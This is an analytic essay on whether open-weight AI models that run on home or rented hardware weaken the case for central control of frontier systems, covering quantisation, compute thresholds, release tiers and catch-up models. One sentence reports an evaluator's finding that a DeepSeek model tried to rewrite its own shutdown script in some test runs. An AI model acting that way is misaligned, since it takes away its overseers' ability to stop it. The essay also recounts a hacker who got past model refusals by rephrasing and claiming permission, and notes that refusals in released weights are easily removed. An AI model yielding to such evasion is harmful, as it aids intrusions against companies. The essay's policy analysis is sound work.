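# Whether capable AI models on consumer hardware undermine the case for centralised control of frontier systems

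## What is being controlled, and what it means to run a model at home

Centralised control of artificial intelligence means applying rules at a few points, such as developers, datacentres, chip sales or hosted access, instead of to every user. Governments and laboratories rely on it to limit misuse, such as cyberattacks or the making of biological weapons. It is practical because frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given date, come from a small number of companies with very large computers, and a few companies are easier to watch than everyone. But some developers publish their models for anyone to download, and some of these run on a computer that a private person can buy. The user can then run the model without going through a company that could block a request, keep a record of it or close the account. People disagree about how much this weakens the case for centralised control,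 and the answer depends partly on technical facts about what a model is and where it can run.

### Weights, tokens and two ways to release a model

A language model consists mostly of numbers called parameters, or weights. In training, a developer repeatedly passes text through the model and adjusts the weights until the model predicts well what comes next. Running the model uses those weights, unchanged, to turn a prompt into an answer. Developers count text in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. Unsloth, a firm that makes software for running models locally, reports in its guide *GLM-5.3-Flash* that the Chinese company Z.ai trained the model of that name on 30 trillion tokens. Asking the finished model a question might use a few thousand. Training a frontier model therefore takes a datacentre, while running a finished model can take far less hardware.

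After training, the weights are a set of files, and the developer decides who gets them. The weights of a closed model stay with the developer, and everyone else reaches the model through the developer's service, either on a chat site or through an API, an interface that lets other software send prompts and collect answers. The weights of an open-weight model are there for anyone to download, run and modify. (The term is narrower than "open source": developers of open-weight models often keep the training data and code to themselves.)

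Alibaba's Qwen4 family includes both closed and open-weight models. In November 2026 the company launched its flagship, Qwen4-Max, with 2.4 trillion parameters and closed weights. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reports that developers pay $1.50 per million tokens they send to the model and $4.50 per million they receive. Less than three weeks later, Alibaba published the weights of a far smaller model, Qwen4-35B-A3B, under a licence that lets anyone download it, modify it and use it commercially. TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) lists several free programs that run it on a personal computer.

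Two techniques help bring the abilities of large models to small computers. Quantisation stores each parameter in fewer bits, which reduces the memory a model needs but also reduces its quality somewhat. Distillation trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, so that it gains some of the larger model's ability. Many recent models also use a "mixture-of-experts" design, in which only part of the model runs for each token. Qwen4-35B-A3B, for example, uses about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters at a time. This saves computation, but all the weights still have to be stored.

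### One model's path from datacentre to desk

GLM-5.3-Flash was trained on a cluster and now runs on a privately owned computer. A regulator could have acted at several stages of that process.

The earliest point of control is the sale of chips. Training a frontier model takes a cluster of specialised processors, which few companies make, and a government can restrict who buys them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues against restricting access to models and proposes building the control into the hardware instead. New AI processors would hold an operating licence that they could check offline, and they would slow down or switch off when it expired. This could in principle control even a machine with no internet connection, but much of the world's computing capacity would not be covered for as long as people kept using older hardware.

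Large training runs take place on clusters in datacentres, where they are hard to hide. The usual means of control is a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a model falls under special legal duties. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) puts the threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> operations in the United States and 10<sup>25</sup> in the European Union. A threshold measures the computation used in training, which is only a proxy for what the model can do. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that distillation weakens this link, because a developer can use it to get comparable abilities with substantially less computation and may stay below the threshold.

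Control can also come from the developer, who picks the training data, tests the model and trains it to refuse certain requests. These choices can be fairly specific. Alibaba said that for Qwen4-Max it kept training data on defensive tasks, such as finding and fixing software flaws, and removed data that would have made the model better at attacks. A regulator can demand such measures, or ask for test results, while the developer still holds the only copy of the model.

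For GLM-5.3-Flash that period ended on 26 August 2026, when Z.ai published the weights under the permissive MIT licence. Release is the last moment at which one decision covers every copy. In December 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which publishes most of its models, set itself conditions for releasing weights. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describes three tiers, assigned separately for each area of risk, including cyberattacks and chemical and biological harm. DeepSeek may release a model that is weaker than the strongest existing open-weight model. A model that matches or exceeds that one needs further analysis, mitigation and approval, and in the top tier the weights stay private unless DeepSeek can document a sufficient safety margin. These conditions are a company's promise about its own conduct, and the reporting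 mentions no outside enforcement, but they show what a rule at the point of release could look like.

DeepSeek's policy also treats the hosted and downloadable versions of a model as separate products that need separate approvals, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). This makes sense because anyone who downloads the weights gets the model without the provider's filters. About a week earlier, the evaluator Concordia AI had reported that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its shutdown script in 12% of test runs with those filters on and in 40% without them.

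After release, Z.ai or any other company with enough servers can host the model and sell access to it. A host can watch for misuse, screen requests with classifiers (smaller programs that flag dangerous content) and ban customers, and a regulator can require it to do so. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) notes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that these measures need control over access, and that no one can apply them to every copy once the weights are public. Someone who holds the weights can often easily undo even the refusals that a developer trains into the model. AISI calls the resulting risk of misuse irreversible, at least for models with dangerous abilities.

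People also copy the files and change them. Z.ai's original weights take up 642 GB. Unsloth quantised them to about 200 GB at four bits per parameter and 120 GB at three. It measured 92% for the four-bit version and 82% for the three-bit version, which is most likely how often the compressed model's first choice of token matches the original's. Atomic Chat, another software maker, describes in *How to Run GLM-5.3-Flash Locally* how it built its own compressed copies from the same weights. Z.ai made none of these versions and cannot recall them.

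*I tested the practical boundary by running 320B GLM-5.3-Flash* (Morishige, 2026) describes running the model four days after its release on a single DGX Spark, a small desktop machine from Nvidia with 128 GB of memory. Ten tasks in Japanese took 29 minutes with the model's reasoning set to maximum and 98 seconds with it set to low, so the model was usable, if not quick. When a model runs on a machine like this, the user is the only person left to regulate. The law can punish users for doing harm with the model, as it can with any other tool, but mostly after the fact.

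### Downloadable, rentable, and small enough to own

GLM-5.3-Flash can run on a computer that fits on a desk because it is a mid-sized model. Many open-weight models are too large for that, and arguments about "open models" often wrongly assume that anyone allowed to download a model can run it at home.

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is the clearest example. Its weights are public, it has 2.8 trillion parameters, and on the developer's own figures it comes close to the best closed models of mid-2026. On the coding test DeepSWE, Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* lists 67.5 for it, against 70.0 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 73.0 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But it needs about 1.56 terabytes of memory, while a gaming GPU, the graphics processor in a high-end home PC, has about 32 GB or less. Kimi K3 is almost fifty times too big for one, even though its weights are already stored in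 four bits each, which is the easiest way to reduce the memory needed. Thunder Compute, a cloud company with an interest in the answer, concludes that the model needs a cluster of linked servers and that for most teams a hosted API is the only option.

Consumer hardware here means either a PC with a single gaming GPU or a high-memory desktop that costs roughly 5,000 to 15,000 dollars. GLM-5.3-Flash fits on a high-memory desktop at three bits per parameter. Unsloth's smallest version of it is 93 GB, still too large for a gaming GPU, and keeps only 71% on the same measure. A quantised version of Qwen4-35B-A3B does run on a 24 GB graphics card, according to 自由時報's *阿里千問Qwen4首款開放權重模型登場* (2026). The published model is somewhat larger than its name suggests, at about 57 billion parameters including some auxiliary components, as TrustList's *Qwen4-35B-A3B* notes. The strongest open-weight models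 therefore do not run on a gaming PC in any ordinary sense, and the models that do are much smaller.

The line is less clear than these figures suggest, because a user who accepts slower output can run a larger model. Williams (2026), in *AI On Your Gaming PC*, describes a hobbyist project called Strata that runs a 125-billion-parameter model on gaming hardware. The model is a mixture of 24,576 small experts and needs only ten of them for each token. A proof of concept named Colibrì runs a 1.5-terabyte model with 25 GB of working memory, so nearly all of the model must sit on a disk at any moment. Ferreira (2026), in *Colibrì proof-of-concept gains frontier-level 1.5-TB AI model*, acknowledges that Colibrì is slow. That might be acceptable for a handful of questions, but it would seriously handicap an automated attack that has to work through millions of tokens.

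Someone who cannot run Kimi K3 at home can rent servers from a cloud company by the hour, copy the weights onto them and remove the refusals as freely as they could on their own hardware. Moonshot AI cannot prevent this. Many companies also host open-weight models made by others, and AISI used such providers when it tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. But a cloud company that rents out servers has records of its customers and their payments, and it can switch off the machines. A government can also order it to check who its customers are. Only models small enough to run on a user's own hardware therefore escape both the developer's control and controls on datacentres. The largest open-weight models escape the developer's control but remain partly within reach of datacentre controls, at least in countries that choose to apply them.

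### The question and three answers to it

The claim that home computers undermine centralised control can mean that they weaken the case for control, make its instruments less effective, or shorten the time it can last. Each version needs different evidence.

The claim that models on consumer hardware undermine the case for centralised control could mean that controlling frontier models no longer serves a purpose. That would be true if models on home machines could already do the dangerous things the controls exist to prevent, or would be able to so soon that the delay had no value. A more modest claim is that local models undermine particular instruments of control. Banning an account does nothing about a person who has no account, but limits on chip sales and conditions on release take effect before any file reaches a home, so they remain in place when people run models locally.

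The claim about duration rests on the lag between a capability's first appearance in a frontier model and its appearance in an open-weight or locally run one. In early 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI put the lag at four months on average for the best open-weight models of any size. Its earlier estimate, from August 2025, was 6 to 12 months for models that run on a single gaming GPU. If controls on the frontier hold only for that long, their value is whatever defenders, vaccine makers or legislators get done in the meantime. Some people call the lag an adaptation buffer, and AISI describes it as preparation time for defenders who have access to the best closed systems. A few months may be plenty for fixing a software flaw, which a company can patch within weeks, but useless against a new pathogen, because there is no equivalent patch for the human body.

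People take three positions on these claims. The first is that locally run models defeat central control, because abilities that first appear in large models soon appear in small ones, which compute thresholds and access rules miss. *Small models, big threats* (2026) and *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* both provide evidence for this position, although they call for new kinds of governance rather than for abandoning it. The second is that controlling the frontier still matters, because the most dangerous abilities appear there first and the months before they spread are useful. People who take the third position care more about how models are used than about who has them, and argue that defenders gain as much from capable, freely available models as attackers do.

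## The case that locally run models defeat central control

The argument against central control begins with a capable model on a machine that nobody else can see into. Several writers supply pieces of it. Put together, it runs like this:

1. Capability gets cheaper, so what only a few companies can afford today, many people will be able to afford before long.
2. Nobody can recall weights once they are public.
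3. People who run a model on their own machines leave no record with a provider.
4. There are far more such people than a licensing body could supervise.
5. Control at a few points therefore fails, and governments should prepare for a world in which anyone can have the capability.

The first four statements are largely true. Most of the dispute is over whether the conclusion follows from them.

### Cheaper, copied and unrecorded

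AI models have become cheaper to train and to use. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic was offering the same performance for a tenth of that (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024, *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*). *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) tracked the cost of using models to reach a given score on tests of science, mathematics and programming, and found that it fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Part of that fall came from cheaper hardware, and part from competition between sellers, which doesn't help someone running a model on their own GPU. For open-weight models alone, with the hardware gains removed, the price still fell by a factor of about 3 each year, which the paper attributes to better algorithms.

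The same data show that prices fell quickly only for abilities that earlier models already had. The price of reaching any given score fell, but the cost of running the tests on new models stayed flat or rose, because the newer models were larger and reasoned at greater length.

It is hard to dispute that a model cannot be recalled once its files are public. Even if download sites remove the files, users can pass copies to one another directly, as Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) note in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. A model can also become public without its developer choosing to publish it. Meta offered its first Llama model to researchers on request, and within a week somebody had leaked it online.

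Joshua Saxe's main worry is that locally run models leave no record with a provider. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* (2026), Saxe writes that attackers who used a hosted model knew the provider logged their activity, so a later discovery would expose their methods and targets. Saxe thinks this deterred many of them, and that Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 removed the problem because a group could run it privately on eight Nvidia H200 processors. That takes a datacentre server, not a home PC, though Saxe expects compressed versions to need less. How much the logs deterred attackers is a guess, and at least one attacker, described below, does not seem to have been concerned about them.

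Bernardi and colleagues point out that a rule tied to a fixed level of capability covers more and more small actors as costs fall, and might one day cover individual citizens, which they consider impractical and undesirable. Defenders of control can use their concession that a rule tied to relative capability, covering only the strongest current models, may stay workable for longer, since few developers will ever be at the frontier.

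In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that malicious actors will ignore licences, that monitoring datacentres becomes less practical as training gets cheaper, and that governments which insist on restriction will need ever harsher measures. Their later essay for the institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, argues that controls on nuclear weapons worked, at enormous cost, because a bomb needs enriched uranium, and that AI has no such physical bottleneck. Advanced chips come close, but only for training. Their deeper objection is that control is "brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint". If one technical advance made training cheap, a country that had relied on restriction would have no other defence ready. They accept that restricting access may help for a short time, but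 they think governments should not depend on it.

### What large numbers do to small risks

Numbers matter here because a small risk, repeated often enough, becomes a large one. Suppose that n people each try to do some harm, and that each has the same probability p of succeeding. Any one of them fails with probability 1 − p, and all of them fail with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The chance of at least one success is therefore

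1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

With p = 0.001, this comes to about 1% for 10 people, 10% for 100 and 63% for 1,000. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured p for any serious harm.

The formula assumes independence, meaning that one person's success or failure has no bearing on another's. Real attackers who use the same model share its mistakes, and one software patch can stop all of them at once. In the extreme case, where everyone succeeds or fails together, the chance of any success stays at 0.1% however many people try. Attackers also learn from each other, which raises the risk again. The formula also gives only the probability of at least one success. That makes sense for a pandemic pathogen, where one success is a catastrophe. For fraud or ransomware, which societies already suffer every day, a more useful measure is the expected number of successes, n × p, which in this example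 is on average one for every thousand attackers.

The answer also depends heavily on who counts as an attacker. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) applies the same reasoning to engineered disease. If E people or groups each have a probability P of ending civilisation in any year, the chance of surviving y years is (1 − P)<sup>Ey</sup>. Sotos took E from the medical literature, in which roughly 180,000 names appear on at least five papers about genetic techniques from 2008 to 2015. If each of those people had a one-in-a-million chance per year of ending civilisation, its median remaining lifetime would be 3.8 years.

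*On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) repeats the calculation assuming that an attacker needs staff, equipment and a lot of money as well as knowledge. That leaves 2,755 entities and a median of 251 years. If just one of them has a 15% chance instead of one in a million, the median drops to 4.2 years. The one-in-a-million figure is an assumption throughout, so none of these numbers is a forecast, but they do show that one determined and capable group can matter more than thousands of people who are capable but unlikely to act.

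The best-known philosophical version of this arithmetic is an argument for control. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom imagines that anyone could have made a nuclear bomb out of glass, metal and a battery. Some people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it, and easily made bombs would let them do it. Bostrom concludes that a world with such a technology would need far more preventive policing and global governance than exists now. The formula supports this conclusion, because restrictions that held the number of capable attackers to 10 instead of 1,000 would cut the risk from 63% to 1%. The arithmetic counts against central control only if restrictions cannot keep the number of capable attackers low.

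### Whether small budgets catch up

In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson of MIT use a mathematical model to argue that "meek" AI models, meaning those trained or run on a small budget, will end up nearly as capable as the best models, even if the leading companies keep increasing their spending exponentially.

They start with a curve that relates training computation to loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token (lower is better):

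L(C) = 1070 × C<sup>−0.155</sup> + 1.7

C is the number of operations used in training. The 1.7 is a floor that no amount of computation can get below, because text is never fully predictable. Ten times the computation removes only about 30% of the amount above that floor.

Better hardware increases the computation a dollar buys by a factor of 1.4 a year, and better algorithms increase what each operation achieves by a factor of 2.8 a year. A developer with a fixed budget therefore gets 1.4 × 2.8 = 3.92 times as much effective computation every year. A leading company also multiplies its spending by 3.57 a year, so its effective computation grows by a factor of about 14 a year.

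Both developers start with $1,000, which buys about 10<sup>20</sup> operations (C<sub>0</sub>). Subtracting the leader's loss from the meek model's after t years gives the gap between them:

Gap(t) = 1070 × C<sub>0</sub><sup>−0.155</sup> × (3.92<sup>−0.155t</sup> − 14<sup>−0.155t</sup>)

The gap is zero at the start. It widens as the leader's extra spending takes effect, and then it closes, because both models are approaching the same floor and the leader gets there first and has nowhere left to go. Putting numbers into the formula shows how little the money buys in the end:

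| Years since the start | Leader's spending relative to the meek developer's | Gap in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 times | 0.12 |
| 3.3 | 70 times | 0.20 |
| 10 | about 340,000 times | 0.09 |

To find when the gap is largest, the three researchers set its rate of change to zero. With α for the exponent, that gives

t = ln[ln(14) / ln(3.92)] / (α × ln 3.57)

For α = 0.155, the gap peaks after about 3.3 years. They call this the inflection time, though "peak" is more accurate. The timing is quite sensitive to the exponent, and an older estimate of 0.057 gives about 9 years. Both figures count from when the fixed budget was last enough for a leading model, which for $1,000 was around 2017.

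A second version of the model is more relevant to home machines, because most people will never train a language model and only want to run one. In this version, the user has a fixed budget per token. The researchers estimate that such a user can run an effectively 9 times larger language model each year. A well-trained model that is 10 times larger also learns from about 10 times more text, so it represents about 100 times the training computation. The gap therefore closes much faster than it does for training, until the user can run the best model available. But the ninefold estimate is based on market prices, while a home machine is limited mostly by its memory, which doesn't grow when rented servers get cheaper.

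### Doubts about the convergence

The researchers found mixed evidence for the pattern in real test scores. Among models that cost between 50 cents and a dollar per million tokens, the best had come much closer to the best models at any price. When the researchers grouped models by number of parameters instead, the data were inconclusive, and the gap looked constant or perhaps even growing. This second comparison supports them least, but it matters most here because parameter count, though only a rough stand-in for training cost, largely determines whether a model fits on a gaming GPU.

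A small gap in loss may also mean a large gap in ability, because small differences multiply over a task with many steps. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes ten steps in a row about 35% of the time, while one at 80% manages 11%. In the researchers' own version of this calculation, the leader's advantage lasts longer as tasks get longer, and breaking into a company's network is a long task. Computer security is also a contest between attackers and defenders, and the researchers note that a slight edge can decide who wins a contest, so a competitor with exponentially growing resources might keep pulling away.

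Their most serious doubt is about the floor that both models are assumed to reach. The two models converge because both learn to predict the same fixed body of human text, and there is only so much to learn from it. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results, breaks that assumption, as does training on text that models produce themselves. A model trained in these ways can acquire skills that are not in the human text, and no one has shown that those skills level off at the same point for everyone. Developers now rely heavily on such training, so the convergence argument describes an earlier stage of the technology better than the current one.

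Some of the same researchers have since found evidence against another of its assumptions, that better algorithms help small and large developers equally. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained small models with and without the main innovations of the past decade. Earlier work had estimated a total efficiency gain of 22,000 times between 2012 and 2023, but Gundlach's team could account for less than 100 times at small scale. Most of the rest seems to come from changes that help only in large training runs, above all the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

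A gain of 100 times over eleven years is about 1.5 times a year. If the meek developer's algorithms improved at that rate instead of 2.8 times a year, the gap would peak after 4.3 years instead of 3.3, and after ten years it would be nearly three times as large as at the faster rate, though it would still close eventually. This calculation probably overstates the problem, because $1,000 buys a larger training run than the smallest in the experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also suggests that algorithms may favour large scale only because developers have been scaling up, and that researchers with little computing power might find methods suited to small runs.

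Slow progress in small training runs may not matter much for home computers, though, because someone who downloads Qwen4-35B-A3B gets the benefit of Alibaba's datacentres without paying for them. But small users depend on large developers continuing to publish their models, so the supply of capable local models still comes from a fairly small number of companies. This counts against the claim that control at a few points must fail.

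### Uren's case against restricting a single model

In June 2026, access to Mythos, Anthropic's strongest model, was restricted because of its hacking abilities. The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, had just warned organisations to prepare for faster attacks using AI. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued that the restriction had little point because freely available models were already good enough for most hacking.

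Moonshot AI released the open-weight Kimi 2.5 in late January 2026, about two months after Anthropic released Opus 4.5. An independent evaluation found Kimi 2.5 competitive with Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on structured cybersecurity tasks, but weaker at finding and exploiting software flaws.

The security firm OALABS Research documented a case in which one hacker used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. He was not very skilled. He edited his résumé on the hacked server he attacked from, which gave investigators his name and education history. His prompts were often vague, and the models worked out the details, from finding weak points to writing the code that exploited them. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its rules and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, he rephrased the request, insisted that he had permission to test the systems, and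 carried on.

Uren infers that the same man could now do this with a locally run model such as Qwen 3.6, and that governments should plan for a time when everyone has a model as strong as Mythos on their desk. Uren calls keeping dangerous models away from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". Guardrails don't solve the problem either, because a model can't distinguish hacking with permission from hacking without it.

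The case supports part of this, since it shows that an unskilled person can do real damage with AI that is no longer the best available. But the hacker used closed, hosted models throughout, and nobody tested Uren's judgement that Qwen 3.6 would have served him equally well. If anything, the case shows that the providers' controls were achieving little, so attackers who move to local models would escape less than Saxe fears. Both writers could be right if logs deter careful attackers but not careless ones. Uren is also more cautious than the headline, and says that open-weight models speed up expert users but cannot yet run whole campaigns alone. So "moot" fits ordinary hacking better than it fits the discovery of new flaws, which was the reason for worrying about Mythos.

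### How much harm the model adds

Everything so far concerns who can get a capable model. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues object that this is the wrong quantity to look at. They propose to judge open models by their marginal risk, which is the harm they make possible beyond what people could already do with closed models or with older tools such as web search. (Sayash Kapoor also co-wrote the two Knight Institute essays, so the objection comes from someone who agrees that restriction works badly.)

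Kapoor and colleagues' framework has six steps. An analyst first names the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. The analyst then describes the risk that exists without open models and the defences already in place, and only then looks for evidence of additional risk. The last two steps are to assess how easily defenders could respond to the additional risk and to state the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. When they checked seven studies of misuse against these steps, they found six incomplete. Those six studies could not show on their own that open models had made anything worse, though this does not make them wrong.

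The formula for many attackers shows why the baseline matters. Suppose again that 1,000 people try to do some harm, and that with a local model each has a 0.001 chance of success, for a total risk of 63% that at least one succeeds. If each already had a 0.0008 chance using existing tools, the total risk without the model was 55%, and the model added 8 percentage points. If the earlier chance was 0.0001, the total risk was under 10%, and the model added more than 50 points. Counting the people with access can give only the total risk with the model, which is the same in both cases, so it can't show how much the model added.

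The number of downloads is also a poor guide to n. If a million people have a capable model at home and one in 10,000 of them wants to do serious harm, that leaves 100 people. If one in ten of those has the necessary skill, 10 are left, and with p = 0.001 the chance that any of them succeeds is back to 1%. These numbers are made up too, but they show how much intent and skill can reduce the number of attackers. Skill is the less reliable limit, because a good model can supply it, as it did for Uren's hacker, but can't supply the wish to do harm in the same way. If all 100 people who wanted to do harm had the skill, the risk would be about 10%.

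Kapoor and colleagues examined two examples in detail and found little marginal risk in the first, the automated search for software flaws. Attackers had long had tools for this, defenders could use the same ones, and the researchers knew of no case in which a criminal had succeeded with an open model. They were writing in February 2024, when open models were far weaker, so the lack of cases is weak evidence about 2026. They also assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, which is less certain when governments restrict those tools. In the second example, sexual images of real people made without their consent, they found a considerable marginal risk. Many of the image models already ran on a phone or laptop, and the researchers concluded that preventing their spread was generally not feasible, which means that local models had defeated central control in that area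 by 2024.

The same test applies to restrictions, which can be judged by how much harm withholding a frontier model prevents, given what anyone can already download. Withholding one probably prevents almost no harm from the sort of break-ins that Uren describes. But Kimi 2.5 still trailed closed models released only weeks before it at finding unknown flaws in well-defended software, so a restriction could prevent a good deal of harm there for as long as the gap lasts.

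## The case that control of the frontier still matters

People who favour central control can accept most of the argument against it, including that AI gets cheaper, that nobody can recall a published model and that no agency could supervise every home computer. They still have three separate reasons for controlling frontier models. A temporary delay can still be useful. Some dangers arise only with far more computing power than anyone has at home. And because nobody can undo a release, there is a case for being stricter beforehand. These reasons support different rules, and a person can accept one without the others.

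### Why new dangers appear first at the frontier

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) shares the critics' premise that the cost of reaching a given AI capability is falling. It sets out a simple model in which the progress that makes existing capabilities cheaper also lets the biggest spenders develop new ones.

A developer invests i dollars in training. Hardware converts the money into a number of operations, and algorithms convert the operations into performance, p. With f<sub>h</sub> for the hardware and f<sub>a</sub> for the algorithms, that gives

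p = f<sub>a</sub>(f<sub>h</sub>(i))

Both improve over time. As they do, a given level of performance takes less money to reach, so more people can reach it (the access effect). A given sum also buys more performance, which helps the biggest spender as much as anyone (the performance effect).

Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with an ability called X and three developers: a company that spends heavily to advance the frontier, a smaller company, and an individual. At first none of them can train a model that has X. As efficiency improves, the big company becomes able to, then the smaller one, and eventually the individual. By then the big company's models have other abilities that nobody else's have. If X is dangerous, it therefore appears first at one of a few companies, where a government has some chance of noticing it, and spreads afterwards.

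The paper doesn't estimate how long the individual has to wait, but the growth rate in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* gives a rough idea. There, a fixed budget buys 3.92 times as much effective computation every year. If the leader spends R times as much as a smaller developer, the smaller one reaches the leader's present level after

t = ln(R) / ln(3.92) years

A developer with a hundredth of the leader's budget waits about 3.4 years before it can train a comparable model, and one with a ten-thousandth waits 6.7. People who download a model wait only until some well-funded developer publishes one, which now takes months. Pilz and colleagues discuss published weights as a departure from their basic model, but for home users these weights now matter more than how long it takes smaller developers to catch up through training.

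Other factors affect how long small developers take to catch up with leading companies. Those companies increased their spending thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021 and keep their best algorithms secret, which lengthens the delay. A performance ceiling, like the floor on loss in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, shortens it. Programs that read handwritten digits came close to a ceiling in the early 2000s, when they passed 99% accuracy. Some dangerous abilities may have one too. Once a model can guide a novice through making a known pathogen, a better model adds little to that danger.

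Some dangers don't require a large model. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the computation that GPT-3 did, and the researchers warn that similar tools could help people design biological weapons. A compute threshold would miss such tools. The claim that dangers appear first at the frontier therefore holds mostly for general-purpose models, and the paper rightly concludes only that oversight of the biggest spenders helps with the most severe risks "at least for a time".

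### What the extra time is for

Helen Toner's 2025 *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* called this period an adaptation buffer, when people know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI and can prepare for it. She agrees that advanced AI models could help terrorists cause a catastrophe and that society is not ready for this, but she rejects the conclusion that governments must keep such models out of circulation indefinitely.

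Toner's reason is that rules tied to a fixed level of capability have to cover more and more people as costs fall, an objection Bernardi and colleagues also make. This is a problem for a policy that tries to keep terrorists from getting AI that could help a novice hack the power grid, but not for one that covers only the most advanced models of the day. She compares it to a world where a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year. Inspectors would start with enrichment plants and end up investigating anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She expects a permanent attempt to stop AI misuse by restricting access to become similarly more invasive and less effective over time.

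She would rather use the time to prepare. Governments could help power companies and other operators of critical infrastructure improve their security, and get the abilities of frontier models into common defensive software before attackers have them. They could also screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and prepare to make vaccines quickly. Many of these measures don't involve AI, and she offers them as a sketch because she isn't an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity. Bernardi and colleagues also recommend adaptation, as a complement to controls on who has AI.

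Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. One is to delay the spread of an ability, and she supports companies' current practice of keeping new frontier models private, with open equivalents following months or years later. The other is to forecast an ability earlier, so that work can start sooner. For example, OpenAI reported that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, which she considers enough warning to begin preparing.

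It matters a great deal when the work begins. Suppose that a defence takes A months to build, that work on it starts s months after the ability first appears, and that attackers get the ability after L months. Attackers then have the ability before the defence is ready for

s + A − L months

or not at all if the result is negative. Take a defence that needs a year and a lag of six months. If work starts immediately, people are exposed for six months, and each extra month of lag takes a month off that. If nobody starts until attackers have the ability, then s equals L, and people are exposed for the full year however long the lag was. A buffer that nobody uses is worth nothing, while one that is too short to finish the job can still be worth its full length.

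Defenders may not be able to start preparing as soon as a dangerous ability exists. Pilz and colleagues note that developers don't always discover what their models can do, and that some dangerous abilities may be found only after the public, including malicious users, has the model. Toner worries that someone might find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. There would then be no time to prepare, because the weights would already be on people's computers.

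In one recent case, the buffer before an open-weight model caught up lasted about four months. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026 and warned that the fallout could be severe if hacking abilities like the model's were to spread. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) identifies Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the open-weight model that reached the same level, and the timeline in *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) dates its release to August. AISI had estimated in July that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind in cyber abilities, according to *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026).

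Lambert had argued in early autumn that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if the weights of Mythos had been public from the start, which would mean that those four months made little difference. "Black October", a wave of disclosures of critical software flaws, followed. By the end of the month Lambert still mostly held the earlier view but was nervous about it, and thought "fine" was perhaps the wrong word for what would be an expensive and turbulent adjustment. The wave is ambiguous evidence, though, because disclosures would also increase if defenders were finding and fixing flaws. The value of the four months depends on what defenders with early access to Mythos fixed.

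### Dangers that need a datacentre

Toner does not extend her argument to loss of control, in which AI systems pursue their own aims and people can no longer stop or correct them. Societies have often adapted to new weapons in the wrong hands, but they have no experience with machines more capable than people, so she is less hopeful that adaptation would work.

People could lose control of AI through recursive self-improvement, in which AI does more and more of the research that produces the next AI, and each generation arrives faster than the last. danielms (2026) calls this the biggest problem people currently face from AI in the LessWrong post *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*. The post argues that open-weight models are not intelligent enough, and can't work for long enough, to start the process themselves, and that smaller developers couldn't use them to start it either,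 because AI research takes enormous amounts of computation. On this view, the immediate remedy is to stop frontier development, which doesn't require banning open-weight models.

The argument comes from an employee of a company that serves open-weight models, who discloses the connection. The conclusion suits the company, but the validity of the step about computation doesn't depend on who makes it. A person with GLM-5.3-Flash on a desktop can ask it for research ideas but can't test them in large training runs. AI-accelerated research therefore differs from hacking, where one copy of a good enough model may be enough to cause harm.

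The best evidence that the acceleration has begun is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on performance, computing and staffing, along with employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain this. METR tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

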